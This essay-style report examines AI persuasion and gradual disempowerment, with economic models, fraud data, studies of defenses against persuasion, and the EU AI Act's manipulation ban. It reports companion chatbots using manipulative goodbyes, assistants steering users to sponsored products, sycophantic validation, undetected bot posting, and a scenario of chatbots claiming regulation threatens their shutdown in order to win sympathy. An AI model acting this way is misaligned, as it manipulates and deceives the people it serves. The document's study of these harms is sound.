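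The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a polite goodbye from the chatbot, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more. Curiosity kept them there, while pushier replies worked partly by making people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment didn't explain either effect. In a sample of people who wrote back to the manipulative replies, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

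Attention is one resource that people without capable AI still own, and these replies take some of it against their stated wishes. The amount is small, since an extra 82 seconds every day would come to about eight hours a year, and the trick would probably wear off well before the year ended. In a further experiment, the manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, so companies have some reason to avoid such replies. The experiment didn't test whether people who have used a companion for months would stay longer, or do more important things for it.

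### A free assistant that tilts one decision in a hundred

Suppose a woman takes 100 decisions a year to a free assistant. In 99 of them, its advice leaves her $5 better off than she would have been on her own. In the other, it steers her to a product that benefits the assistant's owner and leaves her $30 worse off. Over the year she gains $495 and loses $30, so she is $465 ahead of an otherwise identical person with no assistant.

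She would come out ahead as long as the one bad decision cost her less than $495. But the owner has the most to gain from tilting large decisions, because they bring larger commissions. If the assistant moves her $200,000 pension into a fund that charges an extra percentage point a year, she loses about $2,000 in the first year, roughly what she gains from four years of good advice. The share of decisions an assistant tilts is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth having. She is better off than an unassisted person if the tilted decisions are small or easy to reverse and she takes the big ones to someone with no stake in them.

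She may not be able to tell which decisions those are, and the owner may not know either. Companies commonly test different versions of an assistant by counting sales. *TourMart* (2026) points out that such a test gives the same result whether a message finds a traveler a better trip or steers them to a worse one with a higher commission. A company that keeps whichever version sells most could therefore end up with a biased assistant. Users have some protection if they know to ask for it. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two) removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve models tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem.

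Even when she is better off overall, some of her money now goes toward the owner's ends. If 100 million people each lose $30 this way, the owner's side gains up to $3 billion a year. Without the assistant, their mistakes might have cost them more, but the money would have gone to many different sellers. This breach of the strategy-stealing assumption seems fairly minor, because an open $30 fee would transfer the same amount and most users would probably agree to pay it, although they would then at least know the price.

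If the assistant instead tilts how a user votes, she loses almost nothing, because one person's vote almost never changes her own income. Her yearly gain is still close to $495. But if the assistant changes the votes of one in a hundred of its 100 million users, a million votes go to candidates its owner prefers. Each of those users can be better off than someone with no assistant, even though together they have lost some of their power to pass laws that restrain the owner.

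## Persuasion compared with material competition

People without capable AI can lose influence even if nobody persuades them of anything. If the owners of AI grow richer faster than everyone else, people without it will have a shrinking share of the world's wealth, even while their savings grow. How much persuasion matters to them depends partly on how its effects compare with this more ordinary loss.

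A simple model can show how fast persuasion would have to work to do as much damage as material competition. Its inputs are illustrative, not forecasts.

### A model with two channels

In the model, unassisted people start with half of all influence, which behaves like money. In the material channel, nobody changes their mind, but unassisted people's resources grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's. In the persuasion channel, everyone's resources grow equally fast, but each year 1% of the influence that unassisted people still direct, after subtracting any that comes back, shifts to serving somebody else's aims. Both rates compound continuously.

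Only relative sizes matter in the material channel. We can therefore hold everyone else's resources at 1 while those of unassisted people shrink from 1 to e^(−gt), where g is the growth gap and t is the number of years:

share = e^(−gt) / (1 + e^(−gt))

With g = 0.05 and t = 20, this gives 0.368 / 1.368, or about 27%.

In the persuasion channel, unassisted people still own half of everything after 20 years. The share they direct toward their own aims is

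0.5 × e^(−0.01 × 20) = 0.41, or about 41%

To do as much damage as the growth gap, persuasion would have to reduce that 41% to 27%. Solving 0.5 × e^(−20r) = 0.269 gives r = 0.031, so persuaders would need to redirect about 3% a year. The answer changes a lot with the growth gap:

| Growth gap | Share after 20 years | Redirection needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 45% | 0.5% a year |
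| 2 points a year | 40% | 1.1% a year |
| 5 points a year | 27% | 3.1% a year |
| 10 points a year | 12% | 7.2% a year |

Over 20 years, redirecting 1% a year does as much harm as a growth gap of about 1.8 points. Over 50 years, the original rates leave unassisted people with 8% under material competition and 30% under persuasion.

If both channels operate at once, unassisted people direct about 22% (27% × 0.82) after 20 years. Persuasion then reduces their share by 5 percentage points instead of 9, because material competition has left them with less to lose.

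### How realistic the rates are

Most people without capable AI live mainly on wages, so labor's share of income roughly measures what they could lose in material competition. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab.

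FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the labor share fell by 1.6%, or just under one percentage point, in the year to that quarter. Labor income therefore grew about 3.5 points more slowly than the sector's other income, compared with an average gap of about 0.7 points since the early 1950s. In the model, a gap of 3.5 points would leave unassisted people with a third of the total after 20 years. Persuaders would have to redirect about 2% a year to have the same effect.

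These figures compare wages with other income, which doesn't separate people who have AI from people who don't. Many workers also own houses or shares, and some of the best-paid workers have the best AI. The figures don't show that AI caused the recent fall, either. Still, they suggest that a gap of 5 points is high but not absurd.

A net persuasion rate of 1% also looks high by past standards. Between 2011 and 2017, 5% of Americans switched party leaning, which is less than 1% a year. Because they switched in both directions, the net change was even smaller. However, party loyalty may be unusually hard to change, and these people had not spent years talking to an AI companion.

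### Advertising budgets and fraud losses

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay by Beth Barnes, puts digital advertising spending in 2020 at roughly $400 billion, or about 0.5% of world output. Including other advertising probably wouldn't raise the total much above 1%.

Using this spending figure to estimate the model's persuasion rate would be a mistake, because spending measures effort rather than effect. Rival advertisers can spend heavily and cancel each other out, while a swindler can spend $3,000 on texts and get a $200,000 field.

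AI makes spending an even worse guide to the amount of persuasion. If software cuts the cost of a persuasive conversation from $100 to $5, a company can halve its budget and hold ten times as many conversations. Falling budgets therefore wouldn't show that persuasion was declining. Propaganda budgets are even harder to interpret. Barnes guessed that governments and others spend tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda worldwide, but had found no reliable estimate.

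Fraud losses come closer to measuring effect because they count money victims lost. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The FBI lists investment scams as the largest category, at $8.6 billion, and romance and confidence scams took $929 million.

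iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that just over 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. The FBI said the true figures could be higher. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But investment scams made up 71% of the AI-linked losses, and they cost victims well over $100,000 on average whether or not the complaint mentions AI. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI makes swindlers twice as effective.

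These losses can ruin their victims, but they are small beside the whole economy. American households own well over $150 trillion, so the reported losses came to less than 0.02% of their wealth. Even if victims reported only a tenth of what they lost, the total would be below 0.2%, far below the model's 1%. Fraud also differs from the hidden losses that the persuasion channel represents, because the victim's money goes to someone else and property records show the change. Fraud figures therefore don't measure how often people keep their money but use it for someone else's ends.

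### Votes, which rivals cannot outgrow

The model treats all influence as if it were money, but if the owners of AI become ten times richer, unassisted adults still have as many votes as before. Persuasion is therefore one of the few ways to gain control of those votes without abolishing or rigging elections.

We can add votes to the model by supposing that unassisted people start with half the wealth and half the votes, and that the two count equally. After 20 years of the 5-point growth gap, they have 27% of the wealth but still have 50% of the votes, for an average of 38%. Persuasion alone, at 1% a year, redirects both wealth and votes and leaves them directing 41%. The two losses are now almost equal, and persuaders need to redirect only 1.3% a year to match the material loss. The equal weights are arbitrary, but giving votes more weight would make persuasion matter more relative to the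 growth gap.

Averages also hide the importance of a majority. If 52% of voters want to tax AI companies and a net 1% of them change sides each year, supporters lose their majority in about four years. At the same rate, a 70% majority would last more than 30 years. So persuaders gain most where opinion is nearly even, as they do in ordinary politics. Unassisted people don't vote as a bloc, so this reasoning applies only to questions on which most of them agree.

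### Persuading people to change the rules

Taxes and transfers can slow or reverse a material loss, so persuasion about them can matter much more than the direct effect in the model. Suppose a government takes 2.5% of the richer group's resources each year and gives them to unassisted people. While the two groups are equal in size, this lowers the richer group's growth rate by 2.5 points and raises the other group's by the same amount, which cancels the 5-point gap. Unassisted people then keep half of all resources instead of ending up with 27%.

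If persuaders convince just enough voters to block that tax, unassisted people lose 23 percentage points over the next 20 years. Most of the people who lose money may never have changed their minds, and in their accounts the losses would look like the result of ordinary economic competition. The model's persuasion channel does not include this kind of loss.

The example makes such a tax look easier than it would be. Rich owners might move their assets abroad, and the tax might reduce growth for everyone. Companies could also fight such rules with a method from Barnes's pessimistic scenario for about 2031, in which they have companion chatbots win sympathy by saying that a proposed regulation might get the chatbots modified or shut down. This could work on users who would never listen to a lobbyist.

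### How the two channels reinforce each other

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state can each move away from what people want, and that a shift in one can cause shifts in the others. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The systems also serve people because companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

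AI could weaken this dependence in all three places, even if no AI seeks power. A company with machines to do the work has less reason to offer good wages. A culture in which AI makes and spreads ideas could sustain an ideology that would otherwise die out after ruining its followers. And a state funded by taxes on AI profits might give less attention to its citizens, as some states funded by oil do.

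The influence then crosses from one system to another. The paper's example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. The paper also warns that using one system to correct another can create a new weakness. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who no longer have jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. The 2.5% transfer would have the same problem. Giving citizens more direct power over the state wouldn't necessarily help either, because whatever changes the culture could then change the state more easily.

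Kulveit and colleagues raise a serious objection to treating votes as an asset that keeps its value. They expect that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to decide what laws to pass, to draft them and even to explain existing law. Automated police could also make it harder for citizens to protest if a government ignored them. Unassisted people might then lose influence even if they kept their values and their share of the votes. Neither channel in the model allows for this. How far it would go is uncertain. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and remained a democracy, although it was already one when the oil money arrived.

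Richer rivals can pay for more persuasion, so the rate of redirection might rise in proportion to their share of resources. If the rate starts at 1% a year and the growth gap is 5 percentage points, unassisted people direct about 21% of resources after 20 years, compared with 22% if the rate stays fixed. Bigger persuasion budgets therefore make little difference on these assumptions. Persuasion that blocks a large transfer matters far more, so a few votes on taxes may deserve more attention than the total amount of persuasion.

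### The case that material loss dominates

Many accounts of gradual disempowerment focus mainly on jobs and income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path in which AI comes into widespread use, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Protecting people on this path means managing how society adopts AI and making sure they can still meet their needs, and making them harder to persuade wouldn't help much.

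Kulveit and colleagues also discuss an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that competition from AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property. Owning capital might not be enough to protect them. Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Landowners could lose power this way without selling any land or being persuaded to change their views.

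Material competition has one large advantage over persuasion as a way of gaining influence, because it doesn't require anyone to listen. A company that builds a better factory takes business from its competitors even if they ignore it. Persuaders need people's attention, and the reply rates for campaign texts show how hard that is to get.

But this case also relies on politics. People who are losing their incomes can still vote, and many of them would presumably support a tax or a slower pace of change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who thinks material loss will dominate needs to explain why voters wouldn't interrupt that progress. One possible explanation is persuasion. Another is competition between countries, since a country that limits AI to protect its people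 might fall behind one that doesn't. If competition is the real obstacle, even voters who can't be manipulated may feel they have little choice.

### Whether people can regain what they lose

Opinions may be easier to regain than capital. In the experiments with chatbots, most of the change in people's attitudes disappeared within a year. If, in the model, persuaders each year win over 3% of the group's remaining influence while 30% of the influence they have already won returns, the redirected part levels off at 3/33, or about 9%. Unassisted people end up directing 45% of the total, compared with 27% if nothing returned.

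A loss of capital doesn't fade with time, as the effect of an argument can when people forget it. To recover from 27% of all resources to half in another 20 years, unassisted people would need their resources to grow 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, or they would need transfers.

The advantage disappears when a temporary opinion leads to a permanent decision. For example, a country may regret a law after companies have already moved their profits abroad. A deep change of values might also last.

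### Forecasts that persuasion would matter early

Persuasion could matter before material competition does, even if material losses end up larger. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified forecast, inspired by Korinek's work with Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI spreads and then collapse before machines can do every task. While wages were rising, workers would see little material loss, but persuaders could already be influencing their votes on rules that would apply later.

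Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that persuasion tools might become powerful before AI could match human abilities in general. Persuasion doesn't require every human ability, and each conversation gives the software quick feedback to learn from. He thought small improvements could matter, such as software that makes a group's ideas spread 10% faster. With that gain in every round of sharing, the ideas would have almost seven times the reach after 20 rounds. He nevertheless saw only a 5% chance that persuasion was a more important problem than AI alignment.

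He was right about conversation. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan observe in *Can AI persuade us?* that persuasion is no longer limited to fixed messages. AI has since beaten expert human persuaders in text. There is less support for his idea that software would find the right approach for each type of person, since information about the listener hardly helped in the large British experiments. He also expected fewer and more powerful ideologies, partly because large movements would have more money and data to improve their tools. The election evidence shows no sign of that yet.

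Barnes wrote three sets of scenarios for 2026, five years ahead. In the pessimistic set, bots have become very hard to tell from ordinary internet users, which matches the AI accounts that posted undetected on Reddit for months. Authoritarian states also spend billions of dollars on AI propaganda in that set, but the foreign operations that researchers found during the midterms mostly failed to reach real voters.

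Her central scenario has held up better. She expected assistants to be useful but not obviously trustworthy, and expected training on users' approval to teach them to make the best case for whatever the user already thinks. ChatGPT's election answers slanted slightly toward users' own parties, which is consistent with this, though training on approval may not be the cause.

Both essays compared persuasion with the failure of AI alignment, not with being outgrown economically. Alignment failure is a different and possibly much larger danger. There is also no good evidence yet of how much harm AI persuasion has done. The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* mentions reported cases involving suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, but describes the understanding of their causes as immature.

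Barnes's ten-year scenarios may provide a clearer test in 2031. In the central scenario, 1% of people either have given money to a cult that uses AI to spread its message or regularly talk with an AI that promotes such a cult.

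## Defenses that need no AI of one's own

Suppose a retired bus driver has $200,000 in savings and no AI, and an AI system is trying to persuade her to move the money. She could refuse to talk to it, learn to listen more critically, set rules that slow down large transfers, or get other people to help her decide. These defenses don't protect equally well against the same pitch.

### Avoiding contact

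An argument can't persuade someone who never hears it. Christiano doubted that people would accept the isolation this requires, but a bus driver protecting her savings has an easier task, because she only has to avoid strangers who bring them up. People already avoid a lot of persuasion this way. About 99 in 100 of the voters who got AI-written campaign texts never got into a conversation.

Refusing to listen also has a drawback. If the bus driver hangs up on every rival fund, she may pay triple fees for the rest of her life. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* summarizes why it can be sensible to listen to someone who openly wants to change your mind. The speaker may share your interests, offer evidence you can check, or have a reputation to protect. Some claims are also easier to make when they are true, and a speaker may have committed in advance to reporting whatever they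 find, as the prosecutor had.

People who avoid chatbots altogether miss good arguments as well as bad ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Someone who refused the conversation would have avoided the arguments for the theory but also missed the arguments against it.

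If a person refuses to engage with a persuader, it can still reach her through a channel that is hard to avoid, such as the chat on her bank's website or a friend it has already convinced. Avoiding strangers therefore does little to protect her from an assistant she opens herself.

### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Such labels don't seem to make people harder to persuade.

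In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025, later published in PNAS Nexus), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that increase by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and the data rule out an effect much larger than 2 points either way.

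More than nine in ten participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older participants responded somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one, which might help the bus driver a little. The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, and the messages relied on evidence, which may persuade people regardless of who wrote it.

Labeling a chatbot as AI may not make it less persuasive in a live conversation, because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those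 who saw no label remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points. These people also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Campaigns therefore have a good reason not to disclose this much unless the law requires it, and a swindler would lie about the instructions.

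A bank or a library could give people a general warning about AI persuasion without the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by about 48%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take, in addition to the warning, had no clear additional benefit.

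This is the best result so far for a defense that costs almost nothing, though the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Participants read the warning just before they talked, so the experiments don't show whether it would still work a month later or after someone had seen it a hundred times.

Warnings have done less in other settings. When Salvi and colleagues added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to their persuasive bookselling chatbot, its effect on people's choices fell by only about 14%, and even that drop could be due to chance. Voters may resist persuasion better than shoppers because they have an opinion to defend, while someone looking for a book mostly wants a suggestion.

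Flattery seems even harder to resist. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side whatever they had done. A warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. But they were still about as sure that they were in the right, felt just as understood, and were no more willing to make amends. If a companion chatbot comforts the bus driver every evening before it mentions a fund, this experiment is probably a better guide than the political ones.

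### Inoculation

Inoculation goes further than a warning by showing people how others might mislead them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People first see a weakened version of a misleading argument so that they can recognize and answer a stronger one later.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about common tricks, including emotionally manipulative language, scapegoating and false choices. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 people and a field study with 22,632 YouTube users, the videos made people better at recognizing the tricks.

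The protection fades at a rate that depends on the method. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that followed people for about a month, with 11,759 participants in total. A text that prepared people for a misleading petition about climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. An online game had a similar effect at first, but after nine days the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

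The results for videos are less clear. In one experiment, the videos kept 78% of their original effect after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues also write that without reminders the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks. A reminder of how the trick works restored the full effect, while a reminder of the danger alone did little. People who remembered more of the lesson were better protected, so the bus driver would probably need regular refreshers.

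People who can spot a trick in a test may still miss it in ordinary life. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed the video about emotional language to people scrolling through an imitation social media feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when emotional language was the only trick in the feed. The effect on sharing disappeared when the researchers mixed in posts using other tricks or used real posts. A persuader could therefore make the video ineffective by varying its methods.

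*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but didn't help them judge what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Nearly all the evidence on inoculation comes from fixed messages. It may protect people even less in conversation, where a chatbot can give ten useful answers before a misleading one.

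People also have to choose to take part in inoculation beforehand, as the American Psychological Association points out in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. The more basic problem is that most of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments relied on long lists of factual claims, and a true but selective list may use none of the tricks shown in the videos.

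### Rules for large decisions

The bus driver may be convinced by a bad pitch and still keep her money if the transfer takes long enough. Suppose she starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and will agree to the transfer at 60. If a conversation moves her up 13 points, she signs that afternoon. But if she has to confirm the transfer a month later, and about 40% of the effect remains, as in the British experiments, she is at about 55 and doesn't confirm. This example assumes that views about savings fade like views about politics, and that the system doesn't contact her again in the meantime.

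Existing cooling-off rights are a poor fit for this problem. American buyers have three business days to cancel many purchases made at home, but the federal rule leaves out sales made entirely online or by phone, as well as real estate, insurance and securities.

A right to cancel also requires people to act. Salvi and colleagues in effect tested a very generous version of this right when they let people reconsider their choice after learning which books were sponsored. Few gave up their book, whether or not they had known about the sponsorship from the start, but the stakes were too low to conclude much about savings. A rule that cancels a transfer unless the saver confirms it should protect her better than one that completes it unless she objects, because people often leave things as they are.

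American brokerages can also temporarily hold a transfer from an older customer's account if they reasonably suspect financial exploitation. That could stop a fraud, but a transfer to a real, expensive fund gives the brokerage no reason to suspect exploitation. Swindlers also coach their victims on what to tell the bank.

An older woman could also require her daughter's signature on any transfer of money. Suppose each conversation costs the persuader $5 and one listener in ten agrees. Convincing one mother then costs $50 on average. If the persuader must also convince her daughter, it has to talk to 100 mothers to win over ten, and then to their ten daughters to win over one. Each success now costs $550, but a persuader who earns $2,000 from the transfer would still profit. The requirement also gives the daughter power over her mother's money, and some people who steal from the old are their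 relatives.

These rules are useful only if the persuader can't talk her into dropping them. She could arrange in advance that any change to the rules takes as long as the transfer they delay. Christiano worried that people would use binding commitments to lock in a bad view. A commitment to wait a month and ask her daughter is less dangerous, because she can still decide either way.

### Deciding with other people

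People can often rely on someone else's expertise when buying something. A shopper who asks a pharmacist about aspirin can save as much as the pharmacist does. A consumer organization can advise many people at once. If it spends $50,000 comparing funds and a million savers use the results, the work costs 5 cents per person. The comparison might not help with a fund that gives each customer different terms, because it wouldn't describe the offer a particular customer got.

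A union can negotiate one pension plan for all its members, so that sellers have to convince its advisers instead of thousands of people who are tired after work. Members give up some choice, and the plan may suit some of them badly. It also gives persuaders a small, valuable target, because they can spend heavily on influencing the few trustees who control everyone's savings.

Citizens' assemblies apply the same idea to public decisions. Organizers choose members at random, let them question experts and advocates from several sides, and give them time for discussion. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, before the country voted on it in a referendum. Because members are chosen at random, a persuader can't work on them years in advance, but the persuader can concentrate on them once it knows their names. The Irish experience is weak evidence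 of how members would cope with AI systems that wrote to each of them every evening.

A group protects its members best if somebody in it argues the other side. If five friends have all talked to the same chatbot, they may only repeat its case to each other. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone whom a chatbot had deceived then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected each false claim. Someone with no AI would need a person to do this, such as an adviser who charges by the hour and earns nothing from any sale.

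### A false pitch and a one-sided one

The right defense for the bus driver depends on which of two pitches she hears. In the false pitch, the fund doesn't exist. In the one-sided pitch, the fund is real and everything the system says about it is true, but the system talks mostly about the fund's good years and never mentions that the fund charges an extra percentage point a year. The table gives the likely result of each defense, based partly on the experiments and partly on how the defense works.

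| Defense | False pitch | One-sided pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring strangers | Stops it | Stops it, unless it comes through her bank or assistant |
| AI label | Does almost nothing | Does almost nothing |
| General warning | Makes it less persuasive | Makes it less persuasive |
| Inoculation | Helps if she has learned the trick it uses | Does very little |
| A month's wait | Stops it if someone checks that the fund exists | Weakens it, but doesn't supply the missing facts |
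| Limit of $20,000 a month | Caps the loss | Mostly delays the cost |
| Daughter's signature | Often stops it | Stops it only if the daughter asks about fees |
| Independent adviser | Stops it | Stops it if the fee outweighs the fund's advantages |

The spending limit can save her far more in the fraud case than in the case of the one-sided pitch. If she discovers the fraud after the first transfer, the limit has saved her $180,000. With the one-sided pitch, she still moves all her money into the expensive fund, but over ten months, so she pays about $1,250 in extra fees in the first year instead of $2,000, a saving of $750.

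Checking the facts is enough to stop the false pitch. To stop the one-sided pitch, she needs the facts the system left out, usually from someone who wants her to choose differently or doesn't care what she chooses. Waiting a month and then spending an hour with an independent adviser would protect her fairly well against both pitches. This might cost her a few hundred dollars, which is reasonable for a decision about $200,000 but far too much for a phone contract.

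### Blocking good arguments too

A defense that doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest advice blocks both. In the earlier example, a selective but truthful chatbot moved 30 households to a better fund and 30 to a worse one. A warning that halved every household's response would reduce each group to 15. This is an improvement only if households lose more in total from moving to the worse fund than they gain from moving to the better one.

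Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also weakens helpful persuasion. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning about AI sources lowered trust in AI-generated information, although that information was false.

The evidence on misinformation is mixed as well. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people already tend to doubt true news, so making them more suspicious could leave them less well informed. *From emergence to amplification* reviews research in which fact-checks and media literacy tips made people more suspicious of true and false information alike. Inoculation seems to do better. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation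 helped people tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. Against misinformation, a lesson about a specific trick is probably safer than general advice to be careful.

Another reply is that a rule can set the process for making a decision without anyone having to judge the decision itself. For example, a bank that delays every transfer above $20,000 for a month doesn't need to assess the argument that persuaded the customer to send the money. This avoids Dai's problem of telling correct arguments from merely convincing ones, at least for the person who writes the rule.

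The delay often costs little. Suppose a competitor's chatbot truthfully tells the bus driver that she could save two percentage points a year by switching funds. On $200,000, a month's delay costs her about $333. A fraud that took everything would cost 600 times as much, so a rule that delays every transfer pays for itself if it prevents one such fraud for every 600 good transfers. Here too, the calculation assumes that people return after a month to complete the good transfers, but some won't, because the memory of a good argument fades as well.

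Rules like this favor whoever has the money now, which may be the fund charging triple fees. A rule about savings should make it easy to ask for a second opinion and to complete the transfer after the wait. Otherwise, the existing fund could use the rule to trap its customers.

### When persuasion becomes cheap

A defense that works against two pitches a year may fail against 200. Suppose each pitch has a 1% chance of success, and a warning halves it. With two pitches a year, the warning lowers the bus driver's chance of giving in from about 2% to 1%. With 200 independent pitches, it lowers her chance only from 87% to 63%. In practice the pitches wouldn't be fully independent, since someone who has refused fifty of them will probably refuse the next. But any defense that requires her to pay attention to each pitch will get more tiring as pitches become cheaper and more frequent.

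Rules about transfers have less of this weakness because she makes only a few large transfers in her life, however many systems try to persuade her to make one. The bank can apply the same delay and limit whether she has heard one argument or a thousand, and an independent adviser needs to see her only when she is about to move the money. Consumer organizations can keep up if persuaders use a million conversations to sell the same few products, but not if software can invent a new product for each customer.

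Her vote is harder to protect. Nobody can countersign a secret ballot, and a persuader who changes her mind the night before an election doesn't need the effect to last. A country can still delay changes that a majority votes for. In Sweden, for example, parliament can change the constitution only by voting for the same proposal twice, with a general election in between. Persuaders would have to keep enough people convinced for months or years, and their opponents would have that long to answer. The delay would also make it harder to pass a constitutional protection against AI persuasion.

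## The European Union's ban on manipulative and subliminal AI techniques

A ban on manipulative AI could protect the bus driver without requiring her to spot the manipulation or pay an adviser. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed such a ban since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques used on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply to companies that supply such a system in the EU and to those that use one.

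The Act doesn't define most of the key words. Recital 29, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, gives some explanation, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives much more. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission, the EU's executive, wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

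### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

A system breaks this rule only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behavior.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
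4. The person therefore makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example with a sound too quiet to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a moment of weakness. Under recital 29, a technique counts as manipulative even if people notice its influence, as long as they can't control or resist it. The ban is therefore wider than the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence.

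The European Commission says the ban can apply to a system that learned during training to manipulate people, even if nobody planned it, although the word "purposefully" in the ban suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to scam someone. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts by accident usually doesn't count as deceptive if its maker warned users, added safeguards, and didn't intend it for sensitive uses such as health or elections.

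The Commission's original proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques and were meant to change behavior. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, and systems that distort behavior without anyone intending it.

A distortion is material if it goes well beyond a minor influence. The European Commission borrows its test from EU consumer law, under which an authority needn't prove that anybody's behavior changed. It can ask whether the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the targeted group. If the system adapts its message to each person, the authority can consider specific individuals instead. To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI may be affecting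 them.

The ban applies only when the technique changes a person's decision. If the bus driver had already decided to move her savings, a manipulative chatbot that urged her to do so wouldn't have broken it in her case.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum amount. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing $200,000 to a fund that doesn't exist would surely qualify.

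### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, and that materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The system doesn't have to use any particular technique, and an authority doesn't have to show that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that people with these vulnerabilities are already less able to protect themselves.

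One of its examples is a toy that rewards children for taking bigger and bigger risks, such as climbing furniture. Others are an AI system that aims dubious investments at older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and one that shows people in poor neighborhoods advertisements for predatory loans.

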